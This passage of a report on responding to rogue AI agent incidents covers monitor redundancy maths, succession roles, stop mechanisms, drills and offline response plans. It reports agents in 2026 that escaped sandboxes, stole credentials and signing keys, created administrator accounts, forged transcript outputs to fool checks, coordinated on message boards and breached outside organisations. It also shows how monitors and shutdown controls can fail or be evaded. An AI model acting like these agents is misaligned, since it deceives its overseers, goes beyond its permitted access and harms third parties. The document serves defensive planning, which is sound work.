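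| Number of monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 20% of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.020 |

A third monitor cuts the risk that all monitors miss to a tenth if their misses are independent, but only from 0.026 to 0.021 if the misses have a shared cause. No number of extra monitors can bring the risk below 0.02 while that cause remains. If the developer removes the shared cause instead of adding a third monitor, the probability that both monitors miss falls to 0.0064, less than a third of the risk with three monitors that share it. A third monitor is then worth adding, as it would lower the probability to about 0.0005.

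A weak monitor can therefore be a better addition than a strong one. If a simple rule misses 30% of intrusions, but for reasons entirely unrelated to the first monitor's misses, the probability that both miss an intrusion is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. That is almost as good as adding the second AI monitor in the table. If the two AI monitors shared half of their misses, which is conceivable for two versions of the same model, the probability that both miss would be about 0.053, and the simple rule would be the better addition.

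The calculation treats the shared cause as a chance event, so it probably underestimates the risk from an intruder who looks for it. On 19 July, one theft gave the agents both the repository's keys and the sensors' credentials. OpenAI has since concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls. To check that they are independent, a developer can list the login, log source, network, AI model and alert route that each monitor uses, and look for any that monitors share. It can then switch off one of these in a drill and count how many monitors stop.

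### Did false records reach OpenAI's monitors?

METR and a colleague from Redwood Research evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. All the falsifications they saw were small tests of the technique and easy to spot. The finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that no tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors read. *The agents used better integrity primitives than their* says the statement has been proven false.

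The statement is probably true of graders. The forged outputs were meant to pass a transcript check, but METR understands that OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check and that an agent could have passed just by submitting the right answer.

Whether OpenAI's statement is right about monitors depends on which logs they read and what "affected" means. OpenAI gave METR the transcripts, and METR guesses that an AI scorer, if OpenAI had used one, would have read the same kind. If the monitors also read these transcripts, they read some false outputs, and OpenAI's statement is wrong on an ordinary reading. If OpenAI meant that no agent changed a record after it was written, the two reports are consistent, because METR found no successful change of that kind either. The reports would also be consistent if the monitors used a separate record from outside the container, but OpenAI describes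 no such record.

METR did not establish what the monitors read, so "proven false" is too strong. OpenAI's failure to answer that question is harder to excuse, because METR sent it a draft with the findings on forged outputs on 19 August, a week before both reports came out. OpenAI's report mentions agents abusing the process that shortens a model's working history, injecting code into the evaluator's container and printing misleading text, but it doesn't mention the impostor program. OpenAI could have settled the question by adding one sentence on which logs the monitors read.

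The forgeries did little harm in July. The agents had to prepare each one with steps that remained visible in the transcript, and they wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. METR could not rule out subtler forgeries, but argued that if agents had been attempting them, it would have expected to see some of intermediate quality. A responder would still want to know whether a recorded command really ran, which she can't establish just by confirming that the log is unaltered.

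### The claim about earlier detection

OpenAI also claims that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's own timeline can be used to check whether there was relevant activity that early. It dates the first confirmed disclosure of data from a Hugging Face production machine to 04:38 UTC on 11 July.

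| Event (UTC) | Time before the breach |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06: an agent reaches the public internet | 76 h 32 min |
| 8 July, 16:01: agents start a new message board | 60 h 37 min |
| 9 July, 08:30: agents run code in an outside company's cloud workload | 44 h 8 min |
| 9 July, 18:59: agents use leaked credentials to store files on an outside account | 33 h 39 min |
| 10 July, 09:41: agents share 14 working Hugging Face credentials | 18 h 57 min |

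Four of the five events happened more than a day before the breach, and each should count as a serious violation. Even under a stricter definition, in which the breach began when agents obtained the Hugging Face credentials, the first three events happened more than a day before it.

The agents were also easy to detect. METR quotes one that found the board and wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. A monitor that reads reasoning and misses such a passage one time in ten would almost never miss all 50 by chance. It could still miss all of them for a shared reason, such as instructions that didn't treat messages between agents as a violation.

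Reading a model's reasoning seems the right method for this kind of behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that it can be far more effective than reading only actions and outputs. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from many institutions, warns that the method may be fragile and recommends using it alongside other safety methods. A future model might not write down its plans so plainly.

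OpenAI has not shown any test of the monitor. In its report, it doesn't explain whether it ran the monitor on the July transcripts, which event would have triggered the page, or how often the monitor raises false alarms. The closest published evidence is about a different system, which reviews risky commands before they run. In preliminary experiments, that system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every July transcript that OpenAI tested. OpenAI also improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened, and a monitor tuned on a past incident will naturally do well when tested on it.

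False alarms matter a lot here because the agents' task in ExploitGym is to hack. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, staff would have 200 alerts to check, which would take more than 33 hours at ten minutes each. After so many false alarms, they might dismiss a real alert.

The monitor also has to cover the right workloads. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company maintained that it had always monitored its agents closely, but only in the "highest risk workloads". A hacking test without its usual safeguards seems like a high-risk workload, but OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research workloads. The company now aims to cover every workload in which a model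 can use tools.

The current monitor would probably have raised some alert in time, since so many agents discussed their violations openly over three days. It is much less certain that staff would have understood the alert and acted on it, because the run continued after the alert of 27 June.

### Monitoring in degraded mode

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system needs about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. At that rate, a developer running research jobs on 1,000 machines needs another 200 to monitor them. If a compromise leaves only 40 trusted machines for monitoring, they can cover the jobs on 200 machines, and the jobs on the other 800 have to stop or run unmonitored.

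A developer can prepare for this with a degraded mode, a planned and reduced way of working for times when its normal systems are unavailable or untrusted. Events in June and July suggest the following order of priority:

1. **New administrator accounts and login tokens.** Legitimate ones are rare, so a simple rule is enough. Agents created two administrator accounts on the repository within 25 minutes of their first break-in on 26 June.
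2. **Changes to the monitoring itself.** These include altered rules, switched-off logs, missed test signals and any use of a sensor's credentials from an unfamiliar machine.
3. **Outgoing connections from jobs that should have none.** The network gateway can record these without relying on the container, and one such connection was the first sign that the July rebuild had failed.
4. **Unusual activity on shared services.** A count of new entries per hour would probably have exposed both message boards, even if nobody could read the messages.
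5. **The reasoning of agents that are still running.** The monitoring model should start with the jobs that have the most access and the fewest safeguards.
6. **A random sample of original transcripts, read by people.** At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours for a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and many of the July transcripts ran to several million. Staff can only read excerpts, chosen by a random method that the intruder cannot predict.

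The first four don't need a language model, so they should keep working when the main cluster is down or the monitoring model is under suspicion. They produce few enough events for a small team to check by hand. They should run on separate machines and accounts and send alerts through a separate channel. Otherwise, the compromise that triggers degraded mode will disable them too.

This set of checks is much better at detecting break-ins than bad intentions. An agent that quietly sabotages research code, using only the access it has, would trigger none of the first four. A developer relying on them has less monitoring, so it also has to do less risky work. OpenAI made a similar choice in August, while its systems were working. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the company temporarily slowed its work because its standards for monitoring, alignment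 and security had to stay ahead of the risks.

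## Who takes over, and when AI work must stop

An alert only helps if someone awake has the authority to act on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff correctly worked out what the agents were doing but let the run continue. According to Teknofilo's Spanish-language report *Un agente de IA de OpenAI burló el aislamiento del entorno*, a reviewer working under new rules on 20 September acknowledged a top-priority alert within three minutes, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours. Staff had the alert both times, and the weak point was deciding what to do about it. A developer can settle much of that decision in advance by writing down who takes over in an emergency and when they must stop AI work.

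### Five roles and their deputies

A continuity role is a named emergency duty with named deputies and written authority. A developer whose safety functions are under attack needs at least five of these roles. The table shows one way to arrange them, and its time limits are illustrative.

| Role | Duty | Deputies | Written authority | Event that transfers the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident lead | Sets priorities, assigns people, opens and closes the incident | Two, one of them in another time zone | Can take staff off other work and order degraded mode | No answer on two channels for 15 minutes |
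| Keeper of monitoring | Keeps some monitoring going and judges which records are reliable | Two, from teams that don't run the experiments | Can move monitors to reserve machines and declare monitoring lost | No answer for 15 minutes, or a compromised account |
| Stop officer | Halts training, evaluations and other use of models | Enough that someone is always awake | Can stop any AI work without asking, but cannot restart it | No answer for 5 minutes |
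| Evidence keeper | Copies logs, disks and transcripts before anyone repairs or wipes a machine | Two engineers | Can delay a repair by up to two hours, unless harm is continuing | No answer for 30 minutes, or possible involvement in the incident |
| Contact for authorities | Informs regulators, police and affected organizations | A lawyer and a security manager | Can send a first notice without the chief executive's approval | No answer for an hour, or a legal deadline within four hours |

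The incident lead and the stop officer should be different people, because the incident lead may want a suspicious run to continue so that she can learn more from it. The stop officer also shouldn't be the head of the project that would lose its results if the run were stopped.

The last role matters because delays in notifying outsiders have already caused trouble. The Australian government says an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to files on a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. According to Teknofilo, OpenAI first notified the authorities on 10 September, 84 days later, and they criticized the delay. OpenAI may have needed much of that time to discover the access. A named contact with a deadline would at least make one person responsible for any delay after discovery.

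Keeping someone awake for one role at all hours takes more than four full-time people, because a week has 168 hours. Doing so for all five roles would take 21. Only the stop officer and the keeper of monitoring justify that staffing, and in a small company one person on shift could hold both roles for the first half hour of an incident. The people in the other three roles can be on call.

Like monitors, deputies can share a weakness. Three deputies who live in San Francisco and use the same login service are likely to be unavailable at the same time. The 19 July alert arrived just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, when it was just after 1 p.m. in London and 8 p.m. in Singapore.

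### Succession and delegation

To prepare for the loss of a leader, US federal agencies write an order of succession, which is a ranked list of who takes over. They also write a delegation of authority, which sets out which decisions a successor may make, within what limits, and which events start and end that power. Under Federal Continuity Directive 1 (2017), from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, agencies aim for lists at least three positions deep, with successors in different places where feasible. The lists name positions rather than people, so they stay valid when someone leaves.

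An AI developer needs both an order of succession and a delegation of authority. With only an order of succession, a deputy knows she is in charge but may hesitate to stop a training run worth millions of dollars. If the developer only delegates authority, several people may have the power to stop the run while each assumes that another is handling it.

The directive also covers devolution, in which staff at another site take over a function. Leaders can order the transfer, or it can happen automatically when nobody can reach them. The automatic version suits a compromise better, because an intruder who controls the company's messaging service can silence the leaders or send deputies a forged message that everything is fine. Deputies should therefore take over when they hear nothing from the leaders, and hand back control only after speaking to the returning leader in person or on a line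 they trust.

The contingency planning guide for federal computer systems (2010), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies the same idea to restoring computers. It divides the work into activation and notification, recovery, and reconstitution (the return to normal operation). An organization typically activates its plan because of the damage to a system, the system's importance, or an outage likely to last longer than the recovery time objective.

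Those criteria suit a fire or a failed disk, but they fit a compromise badly because a monitor can read falsified logs without any outage. A developer should add a criterion that also starts the plan when whoever is responsible for monitoring can no longer vouch for the records.

Whoever takes over an incident needs information as well as authority. On 5 July, the leaders handling the hacked server didn't know about the message board that responders had identified eight days earlier. They could have learned about it from a short handover note, updated every few hours. The note should list what staff have observed, what they suspect, what they have stopped, and who decided to stop it and why. It should separate observations from explanations so that the next lead doesn't mistake a wrong theory for a fact.

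### OpenAI's escalation rules in practice

OpenAI changed its rules for such decisions after the Hugging Face incident. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. A severe alert pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour, and they then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

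The word "conclusively" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On 27 June, staff let the run continue without having to show it was safe. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop it because the alert was genuine.

But the two half-hours can add up, so an agent might act for an hour after its behaviour first surfaced without anyone breaking the rules. The agents of 26 June created two administrator accounts in less than half an hour. The rule also gives three teams a shared duty to pause, and each may wait for the others unless they agree beforehand which person decides.

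Most of these rules were in force by 18 August. By that date, OpenAI required the monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. On 7 August, it had extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools.

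In late August, OpenAI was still building a mechanism to end evaluations if nobody answered a page. It had also promised to clarify, but had not yet clarified, who decides whether to pause work, isolate systems or notify outsiders, and who approves a restart.

The events of 20 September tested the rules. An agent in a training run found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot, and Teknofilo gives the times from OpenAI's records:

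- 9:50: the agent receives its first reply from outside.
- 10:02: a top-priority alert goes off.
- 10:05: a person confirms that they are reviewing it.
- 12:34: staff stop the run by hand.

Staff were notified in 12 minutes, well within the goal. But if the 30 minutes for ruling out a false alarm began with the alert, they should have paused the run by 10:32 and were about two hours late. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether to stop it.

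The planned mechanism for unanswered pages might not have helped, because someone answered this one within three minutes. An unresolved alert would be a better trigger. The run would stop 30 minutes after an alert unless an authorized person had recorded that the alert was false and why. Acknowledging the page would not restart the 30 minutes.

It is unclear how far OpenAI has fixed this. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* mentions improvements to the shutdown systems before training resumed, but not whether runs now stop automatically when nobody answers the page. The notification goal, the page and the duty to pause are in force, at least on paper.

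### When stopping pays

Suppose a developer's monitoring fails, and staff cannot tell whether the cause is an ordinary fault or a compromise. Pausing the work costs $50,000 an hour in idle machines and delay. If there is a real compromise, each unmonitored hour costs $5 million on average. Both figures are invented. If *p* is the probability of a compromise, continuing costs an expected *p* × $5 million an hour, so stopping pays when

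*p* × $5,000,000 > $50,000, which means *p* > 0.01.

The developer should stop AI work once the chance of a compromise exceeds 1%. Close to that threshold, 99 of every 100 stops would turn out to be unnecessary, but the harm prevented by the other one would equal the total losses from stopping.

Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate leaves out staff time and the damage at Hugging Face. At $50,000 an hour, the same amount would pay for a pause of 80 to 300 hours.

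If an intruder has already copied the most valuable data, stopping might prevent only half of the loss, which would double the threshold to 2%. Restarting can also raise the threshold. If it costs $200,000, a two-hour pause costs $300,000 in total and can prevent a loss of $10 million, so the threshold is 3%.

The same calculation can test OpenAI's 30-minute grace period. Pausing for that half hour costs $25,000, while an unmonitored half hour in a real compromise costs $2.5 million. Without restart costs, staff should pause at once whenever *p* exceeds 1% and investigate afterwards. With the $200,000 restart cost, the threshold rises to 9%. A grace period therefore makes sense for work that is expensive to restart, but less so for an evaluation that can resume where it stopped.

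The loss is the least reliable number in this estimate. If one unmonitored hour of compromise in 1,000 ends in a catastrophe costing $10 billion, perhaps because someone steals a model and uses it to attack hospitals, the average hourly loss rises by $10 million and the threshold falls from 1% to about 0.33%. If the rate is one hour in 10,000, the threshold is about 0.83%. Nobody has the data to choose between these two rates. An average is also a poor guide to a loss that kills people or destroys the company, because no number of uneventful hours makes up for it. But a developer that assumed an unlimited loss would never run anything, since *p* is never zero.

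The probability *p* is also hard to estimate, because an intruder who alters the logs lowers the responder's estimate of it. A developer that counts only its own losses will stop too late. The Tribune reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents, and those organizations bear most of the losses from such activity.

The calculation still shows how low the threshold is under ordinary assumptions. For the worst cases, a developer is better off with fixed triggers that don't depend on an estimate made during the incident. If nobody can explain an administrator account, the developer should stop any work that could have created it. Work should also stop if the developer completely loses monitoring of agents that run without their usual safeguards.

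### Failing closed or working in degraded mode

To fail closed is to stop the monitored activity when the monitor stops working. It is simple, and it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Degraded mode keeps the safer part of the work going under reduced monitoring. Suppose that it stops the riskiest half of the work, at a cost of $25,000 an hour, and cuts the loss in a real compromise to $500,000 an hour. The expected costs per hour are then:

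| Chance of compromise | Continue everything | Degraded mode | Stop everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $25,500 | $50,000 |
| 1% | $50,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| 10% | $500,000 | $75,000 | $50,000 |

Degraded mode is cheapest when the chance of compromise is between about 0.6% and 5%. Above that, the developer should stop everything. This assumes that the compromise hasn't reached the reduced monitoring. If the intruder controls that too, the loss is again closer to $5 million, and degraded mode mostly gives the developer false reassurance.

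A sensible sequence is to fail closed first, then move to degraded mode once staff know which systems they can trust. OpenAI did roughly this after 20 July. It paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way of executing code, then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume. When it later moved work to better protected environments, it prioritized safety and alignment research. That priority is right, because a long pause would otherwise hold back the research needed to end it safely.

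Failing closed can disable the developer's defences if they run on the same models. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. A command that stops all use of the models therefore has to exempt the monitors and automated investigators. If staff no longer trust the monitoring model either, they need the simple rules and human readers described in the previous section.

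### Stopping work without the control plane

To stop a job, an engineer normally logs in through the identity service and sends a command to the scheduler. The scheduler passes it to a program on each machine, and that program ends the containers. These systems are all part of the control plane, and an intruder who controls it can lock the engineer out, drop the command, restart the job elsewhere, or display "stopped" while the job continues. The command may also miss some of the containers it was meant to stop. In July, agents created six pods of their own, and an order to stop every job labelled ExploitGym might not have covered them.

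Ordinary outages show the same dependence. After one disrupted its commercial service, OpenAI added safeguards to stop a particular control-plane cluster from managing the systems that run models for customers. It also began work on a circuit breaker, a mechanism that blocks large unintended changes. A research environment needs at least as much separation, because unwanted changes there may be deliberate.

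Other ways to halt work rely on different systems:

| Method | What it relies on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to run the model | The servers that hold the model, under separate logins | Fails if a copy runs elsewhere |
| Cut the network | Switches that staff control through a separate management network | Programs already on a machine keep running |
| Let permission expire | A separate signing service and a timer on each machine | A stolen signing key lets the intruder renew permission |
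| Call the cloud provider | A telephone, an agreed code and the provider's staff | Slow, and may stop the monitors too |
| Switch off the power | People at the data centre | Erases evidence held in memory |

The best first step against AI agents is probably to stop running the model they depend on. An agent's container holds its tools and files, but its decisions come from a model on other servers. If those servers stop running the model, every agent that relies on them can no longer decide what to do next, including any that staff have overlooked. Programs the agents have already started may keep running, so staff should cut the network too.

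Expiring permission can stop AI work without anyone sending a command. Each job gets permission to run for, say, 15 minutes, and the machine underneath ends the job unless a fresh, signed permission arrives. The stop officer stops the work by withholding the next permission. An intruder who controls only the scheduler cannot extend a job, and the work ends within 15 minutes even if every stop officer is unreachable, provided that renewal needs a person's approval or a healthy signal from the monitor. However, a fault in the signing service also stops everything. The signing key could also be stolen. In July, agents stole the repository's signing key, and other agents used it six days later.

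Whichever method staff use, they should confirm the result with an independent measurement. Processors that are training a model draw far more power than idle ones, so a meter at the rack can reveal that a job is still running when the scheduler lists it as finished. None of these methods works on a model that someone has copied to computers outside the developer's control, which is a strong reason to stop early.

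### False alarms and hostile stops

The more people who can stop AI work, the more often someone will stop it by mistake. If ten people each wrongly stopped everything for two hours once a year, it would cost $1 million a year in the earlier example, about as much as 12 minutes of unmonitored compromise. Many construction and energy companies let any worker halt a job that looks dangerous, and accept some lost time. Their workers can usually see the danger, but a researcher may have only an alert she half understands.

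The larger harm from false alarms is that people learn to ignore alarms. A developer can limit this by stopping one job at a time where the evidence allows it and explaining afterwards what caused each stop. It should never punish someone for stopping a job in good faith, because the next person who doubts a job will then let it continue.

Another objection, that a developer with good safeguards has no need to stop, is reasonable only while the developer can tell whether those safeguards hold. In August, as The Next Web reported, Anthropic argued that pausing its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. After a compromise, a developer can no longer tell whether its safeguards hold, and it can't find out from a risk report written beforehand.

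The most serious worry is that an intruder could halt work to delay a rival's product, distract the responders or switch off a safety evaluation. The best protection is to limit the stop officer's credentials so that she can halt work but not start, delete or reconfigure anything. Restarting should take two people from different teams. An intruder who steals her credentials can then waste money and time but can't gain access to anything else.

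The stop should also freeze a container and copy its contents, because deleting the container would destroy evidence. Some of the July agents considered destroying evidence by resetting containers.

Repeated false stops are harder to handle, because an intruder could trigger them until exasperated staff switch the mechanism off. Limiting daily stops would be worse, because the intruder could use up the allowance and then begin the real attack. After a second unexplained stop, it is safer to restart only in degraded mode and replace the stop officers' credentials. This gives the intruder some of the disruption they wanted but keeps the stop available.

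### The September 2026 pause and how it ended

OpenAI stopped the run of 20 September and also paused, in its words, "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. Customers' products stayed online.

The agent had a harmless task, which was to identify the writer of a blog post. When its search tool failed, it tested its network access and found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. It used the gap to ask the chatbot for the capital of France, received the answer "Paris", and sent 18 more questions the same way. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones.

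The pause was broad because of how OpenAI had justified the work. Its safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The second was only partly true, because the monitor had rated some other signals too low and a separate detector of DNS traffic did not cover the affected environment. Other runs that relied on the same assumptions were therefore no longer justified either, even though nothing had gone wrong in them. Stopping only the run that triggered the alert would have repeated the mistake of early July, when OpenAI repaired one flaw and resumed.

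Business Standard reports that OpenAI could end the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further by attacking it. OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. It also decided never to resume the affected run, although the training had correctly penalized the agent's behaviour.

Training and internal inference resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. The wider pause probably lasted a little less than 11 days, because OpenAI decided on it only after stopping the first run. At the invented rate of $50,000 an hour, an 11-day pause would cost $13.2 million.

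The attack tests gave good reason for the pause. OpenAI set teams of agents to escape from its research environments, and they found ways to break out of sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. After July, OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. Safety functions need logging and authentication, so an intruder can also get out through the connections that keep those functions running.

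OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened the network and resumed training without internet access. According to The Tribune, it also reported that the tests had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors, though this does not rule out harder ways.

Outsiders had little chance to judge whether OpenAI had met its own conditions. OpenAI published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, 22 days after training restarted. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had disclosed flaws found during a separate pilot review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

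OpenAI deserves credit for stopping work widely after a minor incident and for stating in advance what would end the pause. Mint reported that Mia Glaese, the company's vice president of research, had told reporters in August that its measures were "by no means sufficient", and the September tests proved her right. But before OpenAI decided to pause, staff had spent two and a half hours unsure whether to stop a single run.

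### Drills of handover and shutdown

A handover drill can expose that kind of confusion before an incident does. The organizer makes the incident lead unreachable without warning, disables her normal account, and measures how long a deputy takes to notice, take charge and tell the others. The deputy also has to log in, find the handover note and use it to explain the open problems.

A shutdown drill starts with a harmless test job. The organizer takes the scheduler out of service and asks the stop officer to halt the job by another route within, say, ten minutes. Staff check the power meter or network log to confirm that the job stopped, then restart it. Some drills should use an ambiguous alert so that the stop officer also practises deciding whether to halt the job.

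Staff should hold separate drills for restarting paused work. OpenAI once used a circuit breaker to pause certain scheduling operations in its commercial service. Automated systems kept queueing changes during the pause, based on outdated information. When staff released the breaker, all the changes ran at once and took several of the engines that run models out of service, disrupting customers for about 30 minutes. In a research environment, a similar queue might contain jobs that an intruder had added, so staff should empty or inspect it before lifting a pause.

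Drills have to cover the whole chain from alert to halted job. If the page, the answer, the decision, the command and the halt each work 95% of the time, independently, all five work together only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). On 20 September the page and the answer worked, so a drill of those two steps alone would have found nothing wrong.

A run of successful drills is also weaker evidence than it seems. Twenty successes in a row still allow a failure rate of about 14% at 95% confidence, because a shutdown that fails with probability *f* passes all 20 drills with probability (1 − *f*)²⁰, which is 5% when *f* is about 0.14. To bring this upper limit below 5%, a developer needs 59 successes in a row, and to bring it below 1%, 299. If one of the 20 drills fails, the limit rises to about 22%.

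A developer can run an automated shutdown of a small test job every night, so 299 drills take about ten months. Handover drills interrupt people's work and may be possible only once a month, so 59 of them would take almost five years. The developer will never have strong statistics on handovers, and learns more from examining why a drill was slow.

The calculations are also valid only if every drill resembles a real emergency and the system stays the same. A developer that replaces its scheduler should restart its count of drills. If all 20 drills took place on weekday mornings with the stop officer at her desk, they are weak evidence of how the developer would respond to an alert before dawn on a Sunday.

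## Response plans, communications and tools that work offline

A stop officer calling the data centre needs its phone number, the agreed code and the name of the cluster to switch off. If those details are on an internal wiki behind the company login, a compromise can lock her out or let an intruder read them. Responders face the same problem with their chat service and the AI models they use to search logs.

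In 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged company leaders to store response plans offline, including on paper, and to arrange other ways to communicate, according to Digital Watch's *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery*. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, wrote that every organization needs a plan for working without its IT and rebuilding it quickly. The Independent, which reported his words, also reported 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)'s *#StopRansomware Guide* (2023) similarly advises keeping both a hard copy and an offline version of the response plan. This advice is for organizations in general, but an AI developer has at least as much reason to follow it, because the intruder may be an AI agent that can read the developer's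 internal wiki in seconds.

### What the plan contains

A basic plan, according to NHS England's *Principle D1 response and recovery planning*, includes a flowchart of the whole incident, from preparation to the review afterwards, and the thresholds for reporting it to outsiders. An AI developer's plan also has to cover stopping models. It needs at least these parts:

| Part | Contents | What an AI developer should add |
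|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Private phone numbers of staff, cloud providers, data centres and lawyers | Security teams at platforms its agents might reach |
| Roles | Each continuity role, its deputies and its written authority | Who may stop a training run |
| First-hour steps | One page, in order, for someone who has just woken up | When to stop models before investigating |
| System maps | What each system depends on and how to disconnect it | Where to find the list of running models |
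| Shutdown procedures | Commands, switch locations and scripts for phone calls | Which monitors must stay on |
| Reporting deadlines | Each authority, its time limit and the event that starts the clock | Which kinds of agent misbehaviour count |
| Notice templates | Short drafts for staff, customers and authorities | A notice to organizations its own agents have harmed |

The list of running models changes daily, so a printed copy would soon be out of date. It is better to copy the list every night to a machine outside the research network and print only that machine's location and login instructions.

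The plan should state when each deadline starts. NCSC's *Responding to a cyber incident* explains that a company in the UK must report a notifiable breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If staff become aware of a breach at 5 a.m. on a Sunday and the lawyer first hears of it at 9 a.m. on Monday, 28 of the 72 hours have already passed.

Templates save time because outsiders ask predictable questions. NCSC's *Guidance on effective communications in a cyber incident* gives two examples: which services are affected and when they will be restored. An AI developer should also be ready to tell people which evaluations and monitors it no longer trusts, and whether its models have reached anyone else's systems. It often won't know the answers when it sends the first notice, so the template should leave room to say that.

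The first-hour page might look like this, with illustrative times:

1. **0–5 minutes.** Whoever receives the alert writes down the time and what they saw. They phone the incident lead and the stop officer, using the printed numbers.
2. **5–10 minutes.** The stop officer halts the affected work if nobody can explain the alert.
3. **10–20 minutes.** Responders move to a separate channel and check each other's identity. Nobody mentions the incident on the company's chat service.
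4. **20–40 minutes.** The evidence keeper starts copying logs and disks. The keeper of monitoring lists the records that staff can still trust.
5. **40–60 minutes.** The incident lead writes the first handover note, records when each reporting deadline started and sets a time for the next call.

Staff have to practise these steps. In July 2026 the NCSC issued new guidance on response and recovery. A speaker in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* recommended rehearsing shutdowns, restarts and rebuilding from backups, and preferred realistic simulations to just talking through a scenario. To test an offline plan, the organizer can take away everyone's laptop and see how far they get in an hour with the paper copy.

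### Copies, updates and theft

Every role holder and deputy should keep one printed copy of the response plan at home and one at work. Staff at the data centre need only the shutdown pages, and the company's outside lawyers can hold a complete spare. An encrypted copy on a laptop that never joins the company network is easier to search than paper, but someone has to keep the laptop charged.

Printed plans go out of date. If a fifth of the phone numbers on a list of 40 change each year, about two will be wrong after three months. A developer could have someone call every number each quarter, then reprint the plan and collect the old copies. It should also issue a corrected page immediately if someone with a role in the plan leaves.

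An intruder who steals the response plan learns whom to impersonate and which accounts to disable first, and may learn how long a monitor can be silent before anyone reacts. AI agents can make thorough use of such information. METR found that the July agents organized large projects to fool a check they had only read about in the published paper on ExploitGym. An agent that found a response plan in a code repository might plan around it just as diligently. The developer should therefore store the plan where agents can't read it and keep it out of training data.

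Too much secrecy is also a problem, because people can't follow a plan they have never seen. The process itself can usually be public. The UK government published its *Government Cyber Incident Response Plan (G-CIRP)*, including a printable version, but anyone who wants the related national incident management framework has to request it by email. A developer could let all its staff read the general procedure and put phone numbers, code words and alert thresholds in a sealed annex. If a copy of the annex goes missing, the developer has to replace the code words and may have to change the thresholds, but the rest of the plan still works.

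### Communicating out of band

Out-of-band communication uses a channel that doesn't depend on the systems under attack. Hugging Face would have had good reason to use one in July. According to OpenAI, agents confirmed at 21:06 UTC on 11 July that a stolen user token worked on Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, and by 16:28 the next day they held every type of token the platform used. Their last recorded action in the attack came at 14:14 on 13 July, more than 41 hours after they confirmed the first token worked. OpenAI reports that the agents accessed the platform but doesn't say what they read there. If responders discussed their plans on it, the agents could have read them.

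Moving to another internal service might not have helped, because the agents had also joined Hugging Face's virtual private network, which connects employees' devices and internal systems. They could reach 181 devices through it, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology company noze.

Human intruders already spy on responders. In a 2023 joint advisory, the FBI and CISA warned that members of the criminal group Scattered Spider searched victims' chat and email for discussion of the intrusion. They also frequently joined calls where staff were planning the response, probably to learn how defenders were hunting them. In its ransomware guide, CISA recommends that responders communicate by phone and coordinate when they isolate systems, so that the intruder doesn't notice the response too early.

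An AI developer could set up its own channel as follows:

1. **Separate accounts and devices.** Each role holder gets a phone that has never been connected to company systems, with an account at a different messaging provider. They register it without a company email address or the company login.
2. **A fixed list of members.** Only people named in the sealed annex may join. AI assistants and automatic note-takers stay out, because they might run on the suspect model or send the conversation back to company systems.
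3. **A call to start.** The incident lead phones each person and tells them which channel to open. She doesn't send a link, since an intruder could send one too.
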